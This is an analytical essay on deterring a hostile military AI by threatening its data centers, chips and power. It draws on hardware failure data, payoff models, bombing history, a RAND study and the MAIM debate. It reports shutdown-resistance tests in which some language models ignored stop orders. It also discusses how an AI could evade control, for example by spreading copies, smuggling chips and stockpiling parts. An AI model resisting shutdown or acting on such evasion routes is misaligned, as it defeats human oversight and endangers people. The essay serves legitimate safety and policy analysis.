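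A failed training run can often restart on the same machines, so interruptions are a poor measure of permanent hardware loss. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, separates faults that need only a restart from those that require someone to reset, repair or replace hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. Ten produced GPU error codes, and the standard remedy for each code is a restart or a reset.

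*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, also from Meta, has a newer and larger record. In training on about 32,000 GPUs, there were 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPU and its memory caused 31.7 percent of them, or about 3.3 a year per 100 GPUs. Including faults in PCIe devices, the parts that share a server's internal connections, raises the figure to 5.2, though some of those devices were storage drives.

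The 3.3 percent rate is the best published substitute for the 9 percent rate. It covers about twice as many machines and reflects Meta's work to reduce GPU faults. It probably still overstates permanent losses because it also includes interruptions.

Records from an older supercomputer show a surprisingly similar failure rate. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 GPUs that ran in the American supercomputer Titan over nearly seven years. About 22 percent failed at least once in one of two serious ways. That would be about 3.5 percent a year if all the GPUs had run for the full period, but some did not, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

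Second-hand accelerators can be reliable. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) built a cluster from 128 used V100s, a GPU first sold in 2018, and ran language models on it for a year. They had 58 incidents and fixed 50 without replacing anything. The other eight were failures of five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. They had first tested the chips and discarded weak ones, so an untested batch would probably do worse.

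The highest published hardware failure rates come from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. An AI that could not get repairs from the manufacturer would have to accept those losses or find someone else to do the work.

### How a fixed stock shrinks

If a constant fraction f of the accelerators fails each year and nobody replaces or repairs them, the share still working after t years is

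(1 − f)^t

At a loss rate of 9 percent a year, about 62 percent of the chips remain after five years and 39 percent after ten. At the newer Meta rate, 85 percent remain after five years and 71 percent after ten.

| Loss rate | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 percent a year | Recent Meta training, GPU and memory faults | 85 percent | 71 percent |
| 5.2 percent a year | The same, with PCIe faults | 77 percent | 59 percent |
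| 9 percent a year | Llama 3 training in 2024 | 62 percent | 39 percent |
| 2 percent a month | Low end of IBM's range, all hardware, no repairs | 30 percent | 9 percent |

The formula assumes that old accelerators fail no more often than new ones, but Titan's records suggest that heat and age both affect failure rates. On Goedecke's reading, more than 95 percent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. Damaging an AI's cooling could therefore shorten the life of accelerators that a strike had missed.

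The life of the stock depends as much on the number of spares as on the failure rate. Suppose the AI needs 16,000 accelerators to run a thousand copies and owns 20,000. If 3.3 percent fail each year, it can run all thousand copies for about six and a half years. If 9 percent fail, it can do so for almost two and a half. With 160,000 accelerators, it could run them all for 24 years even at the 9 percent rate, which is longer than anyone has kept an accelerator in service.

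A small AI would also need few replacements. At an annual loss rate of 3.3 percent, a fleet of 16,000 accelerators would lose about 530 a year. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. If smugglers got a hundredth as many past an embargo, they could keep such an AI supplied for years.

The second-hand market is another source of chips. Used V100s now cost about $60 each in bulk, but Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s produced only about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 37,000 for eight new B200s. The V100s also used enough extra electricity to raise carbon emissions per token about fortyfold. An AI that relied on old chips would depend less on the fabs and more on its power supply.

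### Lost growth

Without new chips, the AI would lose far more capacity to missed growth than to chip failures. Epoch finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the installed total grew at the same rate, it would be more than six times as large after two years. An AI that had expected to keep its share of that total would have less than a sixth of the capacity it had planned for after two years without new chips. Failures at 3.3 percent a year would remove less than 7 percent of its stock over the same period.

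If chip plants stopped production, the AI could still gain computing power by renting, stealing or capturing accelerators already in use. The halt would also cut off the supply of new accelerators to its human opponents, who would lose their main way of catching up if the AI was already ahead.

### Work that needs hands

A software command can reset an accelerator, but replacing a dead one takes physical work. So do refilling diesel tanks, overhauling generators, attaching warheads to drones, reloading missile launchers, and rebuilding whatever an enemy destroys. People do nearly all of this work today. An AI inside an army could have soldiers do it by issuing what looked like ordinary orders, so at first it might need hardly any robots.

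If the soldiers stopped obeying, the AI would need machines that could move around and handle objects. Industrial robots are plentiful. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 542,000 new ones in 2024, more than half of them in China. But they are poorly suited to this work. Most stay in one place and repeat a task in a factory arranged around them, so they can't go to a broken generator to repair it.

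Humanoid robots could in principle do more. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee agree that these robots are not yet very useful. Cotra believes that makers produce thousands or tens of thousands a year, and she suspects that the main problem is the software controlling them. Lee emphasizes their bodies, saying that the hands lack the touch and precision of human ones and that a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week would not be worth using for most jobs.

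Their disagreement affects what a threat to robot factories would achieve. If Cotra is right, better software could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once, and destroying the factories would not take those robots away. If Lee is right, the AI would need a constant flow of spare parts, so losing the factories would soon weaken it. It would also need people for much of the work, and they could refuse to do it.

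### Drones and their parts

Drones that explode on their targets are more like ammunition than machinery. Ukraine produced more than 2 million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day, and most did not last long. The buffer-time formula given earlier fits them well. Suppose the AI had a stock of 100,000 drones, used 5,000 a day and produced 3,000 a day. It could keep up its attacks for 50 days, or for 20 days if production stopped. A threat to drone production, unlike a threat to chip plants, could therefore work as denial in a campaign of a few months.

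Small drone production is hard to stop because it needs little more than workbenches, soldering tools and 3D printers, and a workshop that loses its building can start again in another. Ukraine increased production under bombardment partly because it had so many small producers. Germany had similarly spread out its aircraft production in the Second World War. If strikes destroyed a third of the AI's workshops in the example, production would fall to 2,000 a day and its stock would last 33 days instead of 50.

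Drone parts come from fewer places than drones do. Small electric motors, such as those in drones, generally use magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals. Humanoid and industrial robots need similar motors. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an opinion article, puts China's share of rare-earth refining at roughly 90 percent. The International Energy Agency estimates that China also made 94 percent of the strongest permanent magnets in 2024, and more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. Drones and humanoids also run on batteries, so the Chinese government could slow the production of both.

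China has already used its control over magnets, by restricting exports in April 2025. Elon Musk then told investors that the rules were affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, and that Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military use. The restrictions gave China leverage over a company making at most thousands of robots, but they would be harder to enforce against someone making small drones. If each drone's motors contained 40 grams of magnets, 2 million drones would need 80 tonnes, or about four truckloads. An AI that expected an embargo could store several years' supply in one warehouse.

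### Few targets, slow effects

Scattered workshops cannot make leading-edge chips. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tons and works in a clean room alongside hundreds of other specialized tools. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even with an experienced workforce and no attacks on the site. The world's supply of accelerators therefore depends on a small number of large plants whose locations are public, and an AI could not hide or quickly replace them.

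The threat to attack chip plants is therefore easy to carry out but weak as denial, since an AI with spare accelerators could finish even a campaign of a few years before it needed new chips. The threat would work mainly as punishment, because the AI would lose future growth.

The AI might also doubt that any government would destroy the plants. Epoch's import data show that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the country with the greatest ability to strike the plants is also their largest customer, and most of the plants belong to its allies. With the values used earlier (a 0.7 chance of success, a gain of 100 and a payoff of 40 for restraint), if the AI saw only a 10 percent chance that states would destroy the plants, the loss would have to be worth more than 300 to deter it, three times the gain from winning.

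A threat to withhold chips is more credible than a threat to shut down the plants, because the plants can keep supplying everyone else. Governments could ban sales to the AI's suppliers, but they would have to identify those suppliers, and smuggled or second-hand chips would still get through. The ban would have little effect on an AI that needed a few hundred replacement chips a year, but it could seriously limit one trying to add hundreds of thousands of accelerators, because orders that large are hard to disguise.

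## Punishment: would losing infrastructure count as a loss to the AI?

Destroying chip plants would take away an AI's future growth, but the threat deters only an AI that minds that loss. Governments value power stations and factories partly because their people depend on them. An AI might value a data center only for the work it can do there, or might not care about it at all. Most of the evidence on this question comes from philosophical arguments and formal models, with a little from tests of current language models.

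The case for punishment has five premises:

1. The AI has goals that reach into the future.
2. Computing and power help with almost any such goal.
3. Losing them is therefore a cost to the AI.
4. The AI can recognize the threat and connect it to its own conduct.
5. The AI expects humans to leave its infrastructure alone if it complies.

If any of these is false, a threat to infrastructure fails as punishment, though a strike could still stop the AI by force.

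### Why most goals require computing and power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an early argument that AI systems would value such resources. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The superintelligent will* (2012). He claimed that certain instrumental goals (goals pursued as a means to something else) would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

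Losing computing or electricity would probably count as a loss to the AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that resources could serve almost any goal by providing extra hardware, backups and protection. An AI would need electricity, for example, whether it wanted to defend a border or expand its own control. States could therefore predict some of what an AI would want without knowing its final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point about instrumental goals in general.

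Critics accept part of this argument but doubt how much it can predict. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines agents with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality only biases them toward certain choices, such as preserving their desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that such an argument identifies an incentive but does not predict behavior, because it leaves out the incentive's strength.

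Deterrence depends on that strength. The AI acts if p × V − q × L > U, and at the starting values it holds back only if the loss L exceeds 60. Instrumental convergence supports only the claim that L is greater than zero. If the AI values its infrastructure purely as a means, L also can't exceed the value of what the AI would have achieved with the infrastructure destroyed in the strike.

An AI may also have several goals that conflict. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that self-preservation could help with one goal and interfere with another, so the value of self-preservation depends on how the AI weighs those goals. A military AI might accept losing all its data centers if that let it hold a piece of territory, much as soldiers sometimes accept their own deaths.

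L could also be larger than the argument suggests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an AI could come to treat staying switched on as an end in itself. Such an AI would be easier to punish, because shutdown would be a loss to it even when it had nothing left to do.

Humans would also respond to what the AI wants. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that convergence has exceptions when other agents' actions depend on the AI's goals, and deterrence is such a case. If humans know that an AI values its data centers, they have a reason to threaten those data centers. The AI might therefore do better by not caring about them, or by convincing humans that it doesn't.

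### Goals that the AI can finish quickly

Suppose an AI wants only to sink a particular fleet. Once it has done so, it has no further use for its data centers, and destroying them costs it nothing. Punishment then hurts only if the attack fails, and the expected penalty falls from q × L to

q × (1 − p) × L

At the starting values (p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and L = 40), this lowers the expected penalty from 20 to 6. The loss would have to exceed 200 to deter the AI, compared with 60 before. Raising q to 0.8 was enough to deter the AI in the original example, but it no longer is, because acting is now worth 60.4 and holding back is worth 40.

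An AI that wanted to hold territory or stay in control would go on needing its infrastructure after winning, so this objection would not apply to it. It could still care too little about the future. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one period later. If data centers are worth 4 units a year to the AI, starting now, and the discount factor is d, losing them permanently costs it

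4 / (1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the loss is 40, as in the original example. With d = 0.5, the loss is only 8, and acting would still be worth 62 even if punishment were certain.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) predicts that a very advanced AI will be patient because backups give it no natural lifespan. But an AI could last for centuries and still give little weight to anything beyond next month. It might also expect a short future. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that a self-preserving AI that knows a new version will replace it might act urgently, even if unsure of success. Armed forces update their software regularly, so a military AI could easily be in that position.

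Some researchers want to train AI systems to have short-term preferences so that they are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire with a powerful AI, because it would have no reason to hold back now for later gains. The same training would weaken any threat of losses that would come after the attack.

### Copies and indifference to survival

A human leader who dies can't carry on the war, but an AI's weights may be stored at several sites, so it could continue from another copy. If the AI cares about an outcome in the world, it may not care which copy achieves it. Losing one data center might then matter very little to an AI with spare machines elsewhere. To punish such an AI, states would have to reduce its total capacity enough to slow its plans.

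An AI might also be indifferent to its own survival by design. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes systems that place no value on continuing to exist and can't include their own existence as a variable when they plan. In related work that Thorstad discusses, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer.

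In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Ordinary agents often learn to press it because a longer game lets them collect more coins. The specially trained agents choose at random between the short and long games, then collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Thorstad objects that choosing at random sacrifices performance, since a longer run often lets an agent do more good.

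Training that stops an AI from resisting shutdown would also make the threat of shutdown useless as punishment. But Cullen's agents still prefer more coins to fewer when the length of the game is the same, so an AI trained this way might ignore a threat to turn it off but respond to a threat to leave it running on half its accelerators. Results from grid games are weak evidence about military systems. Also, a state that could no longer change its AI's goals couldn't train it to be indifferent to shutdown.

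### Tests of current models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, some language models acted to avoid shutdown or ignored orders to stop. How often they did so varied widely with the model, the task and the instructions, which is one reason to doubt that the tests show a stable preference for staying on.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models in *ShutdownMod*. One model failed to comply in 0.9 percent of runs on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 percent on another. On the second set, the rate rose to 47.5 percent when the model had no way to check who had sent the order. When models gave a reason, it was often unfinished work or doubt that the order was genuine.

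Thorstad cites an experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more strongly in that case. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model is motivated by self-preservation.

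Shutdown tests are also limited as evidence about deterrence because they measure how a model responds to an order to stop. Punishment would work only if the model would give up one of its goals to keep its machines.

### Recognizing the threat

The AI has to believe that a threat is real and know which of its actions would trigger the response. On one of Biyani and colleagues' three task sets, suspicion of the order accounted for 38.6 percent of models' failures to comply. Most models complied more often when they could check a digital signature. States might therefore need to authenticate their threats as well as any stand-down orders.

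Threats are harder to use against a group of copies with no single decision-maker. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. Copies of the same model would probably reason alike, though, so their choices would not be fully independent, and a threat that failed to convince one might fail to convince most of them.

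The effect of punishment depends on what the AI's copies care about. If they share a goal, each treats a loss to the group as a loss to its own plans, so a threat to the group can deter them even without a central command. If each copy cares only about its own task, a strike that does 40 units of damage to a group of 1,000 copies does only 0.04 units to the average copy. A copy could then start an attack for its own benefit while the others bear nearly all the damage from the response.

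*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021), an early proposal for deterring a superintelligent AI, tries to avoid this problem by keeping AI systems separate and identifiable, so that humans could delete an offender and leave the rest running. Strikes on shared data centers can't be that selective. However, the proposal requires new hardware in practically every computing device, and the paper does not show that the plan would work against an AI skilled at breaking into computers.

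### Two views of whether deterrence applies

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on an uncontrolled AI. But they also describe that AI as self-preserving, which would give it something to lose. They recommend preparing response teams and supplies in advance, which could be useful whatever the AI valued.

Thompson starts with a case in which humans can still punish. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy or steal it. If it steals, humans can take the zinc back and impose penalties such as fines, limits on electricity and computing, or loss of internet access. The AI would most like to steal without punishment, but it prefers trading to being punished for stealing, so it trades if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will do so if punishing the theft is less bad for them than tolerating it.

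Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move some of their production to a rival AI. A harsher version has no rival, and people produce less if the AI takes everything. In both cases the AI may limit what it takes so that it can take more later. Suppose taking everything yields 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterward, while taking a moderate amount yields 40 every year. The AI chooses moderation if its discount factor is at least two-thirds. In the last version the AI has only one chance to take anything, so people produce the bare minimum unless it pays them in advance.

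The first case is closest to a threat against infrastructure, but Thompson stipulates that the penalty is bad enough that the AI prefers to trade. The model therefore can't show that a real AI would mind losing electricity or computing. It also assumes perfect assurance, meaning that humans never punish an AI that trades.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers arises because they consider AIs of different strengths. Thompson agrees that sanctions would be pointless against an AI far stronger than any government, which is close to the case that worries Generous and colleagues.

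### What happens without assurance

Suppose the AI thinks humans might strike even if it complies. Let s be its estimate of that chance, and assume that the strike would cost it the same loss L as punishment for an attack. Its payoff from holding back is then U − s × L, and it acts if

p × V − (q − s) × L > U

Punishment therefore deters only to the extent that attacking makes a strike more likely. With L = 40 and s = 0.5, the payoff from holding back falls from 40 to 20.

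| Case | Value of acting | If holding back is worth 40 | If holding back is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | The AI acts | The AI acts |
| Stronger denial (p = 0.5) | 30 | The AI holds back | The AI acts |
| Stronger punishment (q = 0.8) | 38 | The AI holds back | The AI acts |
| Both together | 18 | The AI holds back | The AI holds back |

Neither the stronger denial nor the stronger punishment now deters by itself. Even certain punishment would leave acting worth 30. In this example, the stronger punishment also stops working once the AI sees more than a 5 percent chance of a strike despite compliance, while the stronger denial works until that chance passes 25 percent.

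*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* reaches a similar result for an AI that plans over many periods. While the AI cooperates, it earns a reward each period but faces a constant risk that humans will shut it down for good. It can instead fight, taking a one-time loss, after which it is safe. With a reward of 1 per period and a discount factor of 0.99, fighting is worth 99 minus that loss.

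| Chance of shutdown per period while cooperating | Value of cooperating | Cost of fighting needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 percent | 91 | More than 8 |
| 1 percent | 50 | More than 49 |
| 5 percent | 17 | More than 82 |

If each period is a month, a 1 percent risk adds up to about 11 percent a year, which is enough to halve the value of cooperating. The model probably makes fighting look too attractive, because the AI always wins in it. But it does show that a patient AI, which cares more about a threatened loss, also has more to gain from permanently removing the threat.

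A military AI would have several reasons to expect harm even if it complied. Its country's enemies might bomb its data centers as part of an ordinary war, whatever the AI did. Monitors might mistake harmless computing for preparation and raise the alarm. Its own government would want to retrain or replace it as soon as that was safe, and to the AI, retraining that changed its goals could be as bad as destruction.

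Humans would have trouble trusting the AI too. Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to keep a bargain only until it is strong enough to take over. If governments believed this, they would have a reason to strike while they still could, and an AI that understood their reasoning would discount their promises.

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest giving cooperative AI systems protected storage, which they call shelters, so that the systems could survive a general shutdown. This would preserve an AI's weights, but an AI in storage can't pursue its goals unless someone restarts it. An AI that valued accelerators and electricity as a means to its goals might prefer a guarantee that some would keep running, but it would have to believe that later governments would honor the guarantee. A state that relied on the AI for air defense would have its own reason to do so, but it would also be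 more reluctant to carry out its threat.

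## Denial: could strikes stop the AI from succeeding?

An AI that places no value on its data centers may still need them to win, and deterrence by denial relies on this need. It works if the AI never starts its plan because it expects strikes to remove so much of its capacity, so soon, that the plan would probably fail. The evidence, none of which comes from an attempt to deter an AI, consists of the record of bombing, a desk study of measures against an AI that has already spread, and a debate about governments sabotaging one another.

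### Denial and defeat

Denial works only if the AI foresees the strike and therefore never attacks. Destroying its data centers during an attack would defeat the AI by what Schelling called brute force, rather than deter it.

States can keep plans to defeat the AI secret, because a strike works just as well if the AI doesn't expect it. But to deter the AI, they have to reveal enough to convince it that a strike would work, and that information may help it prepare.

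Deterrence can also succeed with strikes that would more often fail than work. In the running example, success is worth 100 to the AI, restraint is worth 40, and its chance of success is 0.7. Suppose the AI does not care about its infrastructure apart from the plan, so that the punishment term q × L is zero. If h is the chance that strikes would stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, the AI acts if

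0.7 × (1 − h) × 100 > 40

It holds back once it puts h above about 43 percent.

That chance depends on monitors noticing the attack in time, governments agreeing to strike, and the strikes removing enough capacity. If the chances of these steps are 80, 70 and 80 percent, each assuming the previous step succeeds, h is about 45 percent and the AI holds back. If the chance of detection drops to 70 percent, h falls to about 39 percent and the AI acts. These numbers are invented to show how weak detection could cancel out a strong strike force.

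### What denial assumes about the AI

Punishment can deter an AI only if it has long-term goals and minds losing its machines. Denial requires neither, only that the AI wants its plan to succeed, depends on something that strikes can take away, and can foresee the strikes. An AI that wants only to sink a particular fleet has little to fear from punishment afterward, but if it needs a data center during the operation, a threat to that data center makes the sinking less likely. The same is true of an AI trained to be indifferent to shutdown, as long as it still cares about its task.

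Denial requires the AI to prefer restraint to a probable failure. If it expects humans to retrain or dismantle it whatever it does, restraint may be worth nothing to it, in which case even a small chance of success is worth taking. Assurance therefore still matters, though in the earlier example denial could deter an AI that doubted the assurance too much for punishment to work.

Denial also requires the AI to judge its chances realistically. Governments have often started wars they were likely to lose, and an AI could also overrate its plan.

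### Punishment and denial in the record of bombing

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of threat is *Bombing to Win* (1996), in which the political scientist Robert Pape studied air campaigns intended to make governments give in. In a later article for the US Air Force's Air University, he puts the total at 40 cases, from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He distinguished four strategies. Punishment hurts civilians, risk raises their suffering step by step, decapitation targets leaders, and denial uses military means to keep the target from reaching its political goals. Pape concluded that denial was the strategy that worked. According to study notes on the book, he also thought that punishment almost never succeeds in conventional wars unless the stakes are low.

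Horowitz and Reiter's statistical study *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) supports the same conclusion. It examined all attempts to coerce through air power between 1917 and 1999. Of 53 attempts, 19 succeeded, according to the passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Attempts were more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable, but civilian vulnerability made no difference. They succeeded less often when the attacker demanded a change of leadership. Demanding that an AI accept retraining or replacement is similar, so states might succeed more often by demanding only that it refrain from an attack.

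Scholars found Pape's division of cases into four categories too mechanistic, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and more recent work on the Second World War finds that strategic bombing was valuable mainly because it helped armies and navies. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critical article named after Pape's book, similarly criticizes him for judging air operations in isolation from surrounding operations. If these critics are right, strikes on an AI's data centers would be most effective when combined with other measures, such as soldiers taking over its power stations and governments freezing its purchases.

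Pape's finding on punishment is hard to apply to an AI, because bombed populations held out partly out of nationalism and an AI has no population. His finding on denial applies better because it depends on whether the adversary's plan can still work. But nearly all of these bombing campaigns tried to make a government stop something it was already doing, which is usually harder than persuading it not to start.

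### German oil in 1944

The Allied attack on German fuel production is the clearest case of bombing that deprived armed forces of a supply they depended on. Germany had little crude oil and made nearly all its aviation fuel from coal, in about a dozen large synthetic-fuel plants. American bombers attacked several of these plants on May 12, 1944, and again on May 28. The main campaign followed the Normandy landings in June.

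After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study, obtained almost complete records of the German oil industry. Its summary report gives these figures for aviation gasoline from the synthetic plants:

| Month in 1944 | Output |
|---|---|
| April, before the attacks | 175,000 tons |
| July | 30,000 tons |
| September | 5,000 tons |

Output recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed at a fraction of its old level. Germany had been using more fuel than it produced since May, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. It built more aircraft in 1944 than in any earlier year, yet it had to cut pilot training to save fuel. The survey reports that in early 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no gasoline.

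Pape considered the campaign less important. SAASS Wiki's *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)*, a set of students' notes, summarizes his view as "oil shortages not critical". Such brief notes are weak evidence of his reasoning, but the difference is probably due in part to the question each addressed. The survey measured what bombing did to fuel and to the forces that used it, whereas Pape asked whether it made Germany give in. Germany fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. The oil campaign is therefore strong evidence that strikes can stop a military machine, which makes it an example of defeat, but it cannot show that the prospect of losing the oil plants would have kept Hitler from going to war.

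### Why oil worked, and whether an AI has an equivalent

Oil was a good target partly because a few large plants made most of it. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing the plants, spreading them out and building new ones underground. But the plants were too big and complex to break up easily, and most of this program was unfinished when the war ended. Aircraft also had no other fuel they could use in quantity.

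The attackers also kept coming back. Crews at Leuna, one of the largest plants, had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and it took 22 raids over a year to hold its average output to 9 percent of capacity. By contrast, the raids on ball bearings were interrupted. American bombers hit Schweinfurt, the town that made about half of Germany's bearings, hard in August and October 1943, but their losses were so heavy that they stayed away for four months. Germany used that time to move machinery and redesign equipment to need fewer bearings, and the survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

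Accelerators, like aviation fuel, have no good substitute, because other processors would run a large model far too slowly. Data centers are also harder to restore than oil plants. A damaged oil plant could produce again within days, while Amazon's sites in the Gulf were still out of service almost eight months after the first strikes. Attackers might therefore need fewer repeat strikes on a data center than on an oil plant.

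Unlike an oil plant, a model can start again wherever there are enough free accelerators. The targets therefore include every site the AI could use, which may be many more than it is using. If the AI needs to run only 1,000 copies of itself, states would have to guard or switch off every ordinary data center that has enough power and that the AI could get into. An AI that needs 100,000 copies can run in fewer places, and destroying a few large campuses could ruin its plan unless it had already taken over many smaller sites.

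The other difficulty is that strikes may take effect too slowly. The oil raids took about four months to push output to its lowest point, and German stocks lasted a little longer. An AI that needed only three weeks to carry out its plan would have finished by then. Chip plants are the closest match to the oil plants, but an AI could operate without them for years.

 

### Measures against an AI that has already spread

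Denial is hardest against an AI with copies all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, November 2025), assesses three measures against such an AI. The paper assumes that the AI is spreading or has spread worldwide, that it threatens human survival or the continuity of the American government, and that the United States has to act quickly and alone.

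| Measure | What would have to be true | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions | Enough electronics fail, enough weapons are available, the AI suffers more than its human opponents, and no nuclear power retaliates | Probably not viable |
| Global internet shutdown | Washington quickly gains control over network operators in many countries, and the AI finds no other routes | Very difficult, and it would contain the AI without removing it |
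| Specialized AI tools | The tools can compete with the rogue AI without becoming a danger themselves | Perhaps the most promising, but speculative |

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Its effect on data centers is uncertain, because buildings shield the equipment inside and nobody could measure the effect without setting off a pulse. In an extreme example, Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear weapons. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the pulse might leave it better off than the people fighting it.

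Vermeer considers it impossible to physically shut down the whole internet on any useful timescale because it has so many routes, including private cables and satellites. Cutting the busiest connections could still slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but humans would then have to remove each copy without the internet.

One kind of specialized tool would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs. The other would find copies of the AI and delete them. Both would need strong hacking abilities, and the limits that kept a hunting program under human control might also make it too weak. But the hunting program would have whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen machines.

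Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper is a preliminary study based on published research, with no experiments or simulations. It sets aside deterrence and more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, both of which might work better before the AI has spread.

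The finding suggests that these threats could deter an AI only before it spreads widely. Once it had copies everywhere, it would have little reason to think that any of the three measures could stop it. While still confined to a few known data centers, it might take a threat to them seriously, but it would also know that each new copy weakens the threat. States would therefore have to deter it from spreading as well as from attacking.

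### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal for threatening AI infrastructure is about deterring governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. Other states would threaten to disable the project first, a standoff the three call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

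The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then, only as a last resort, to strikes on data centers. Further escalation would mean wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, at which point, as MIRI observes, denial turns into punishment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents such as the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear program, and adds that a stable standoff would need each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

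Critics doubt that sabotage could do more than cause delay. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. MIRI also points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

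Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that large AI projects are very vulnerable because their data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Defending all of this would slow a country down in the race. The UAE's interest in putting some data centers inside mountains shows that governments may accept some of that delay, though the plan there covers sensitive data and not the largest training sites.

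Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a sharper objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the rival to spend money on protection and push it toward less dangerous methods. They also doubt that a state would continue if it faced a determined response. Their first answer describes benefits of a threat that has failed to deter, so the dispute depends mostly on the second, for which there is no direct evidence.

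The two sides also disagree about red lines. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but AI improves gradually, so Wildeford and Delaney (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) ask at what point a rival would decide to strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague limits can deter too. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat.

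That example also counts against MAIM, because a state that sabotages American data centers might provoke the same response. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better security could rule out the less escalatory options and leave only missiles, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

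In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Given that, he estimates a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and, if they would, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and another could reasonably choose very different ones.

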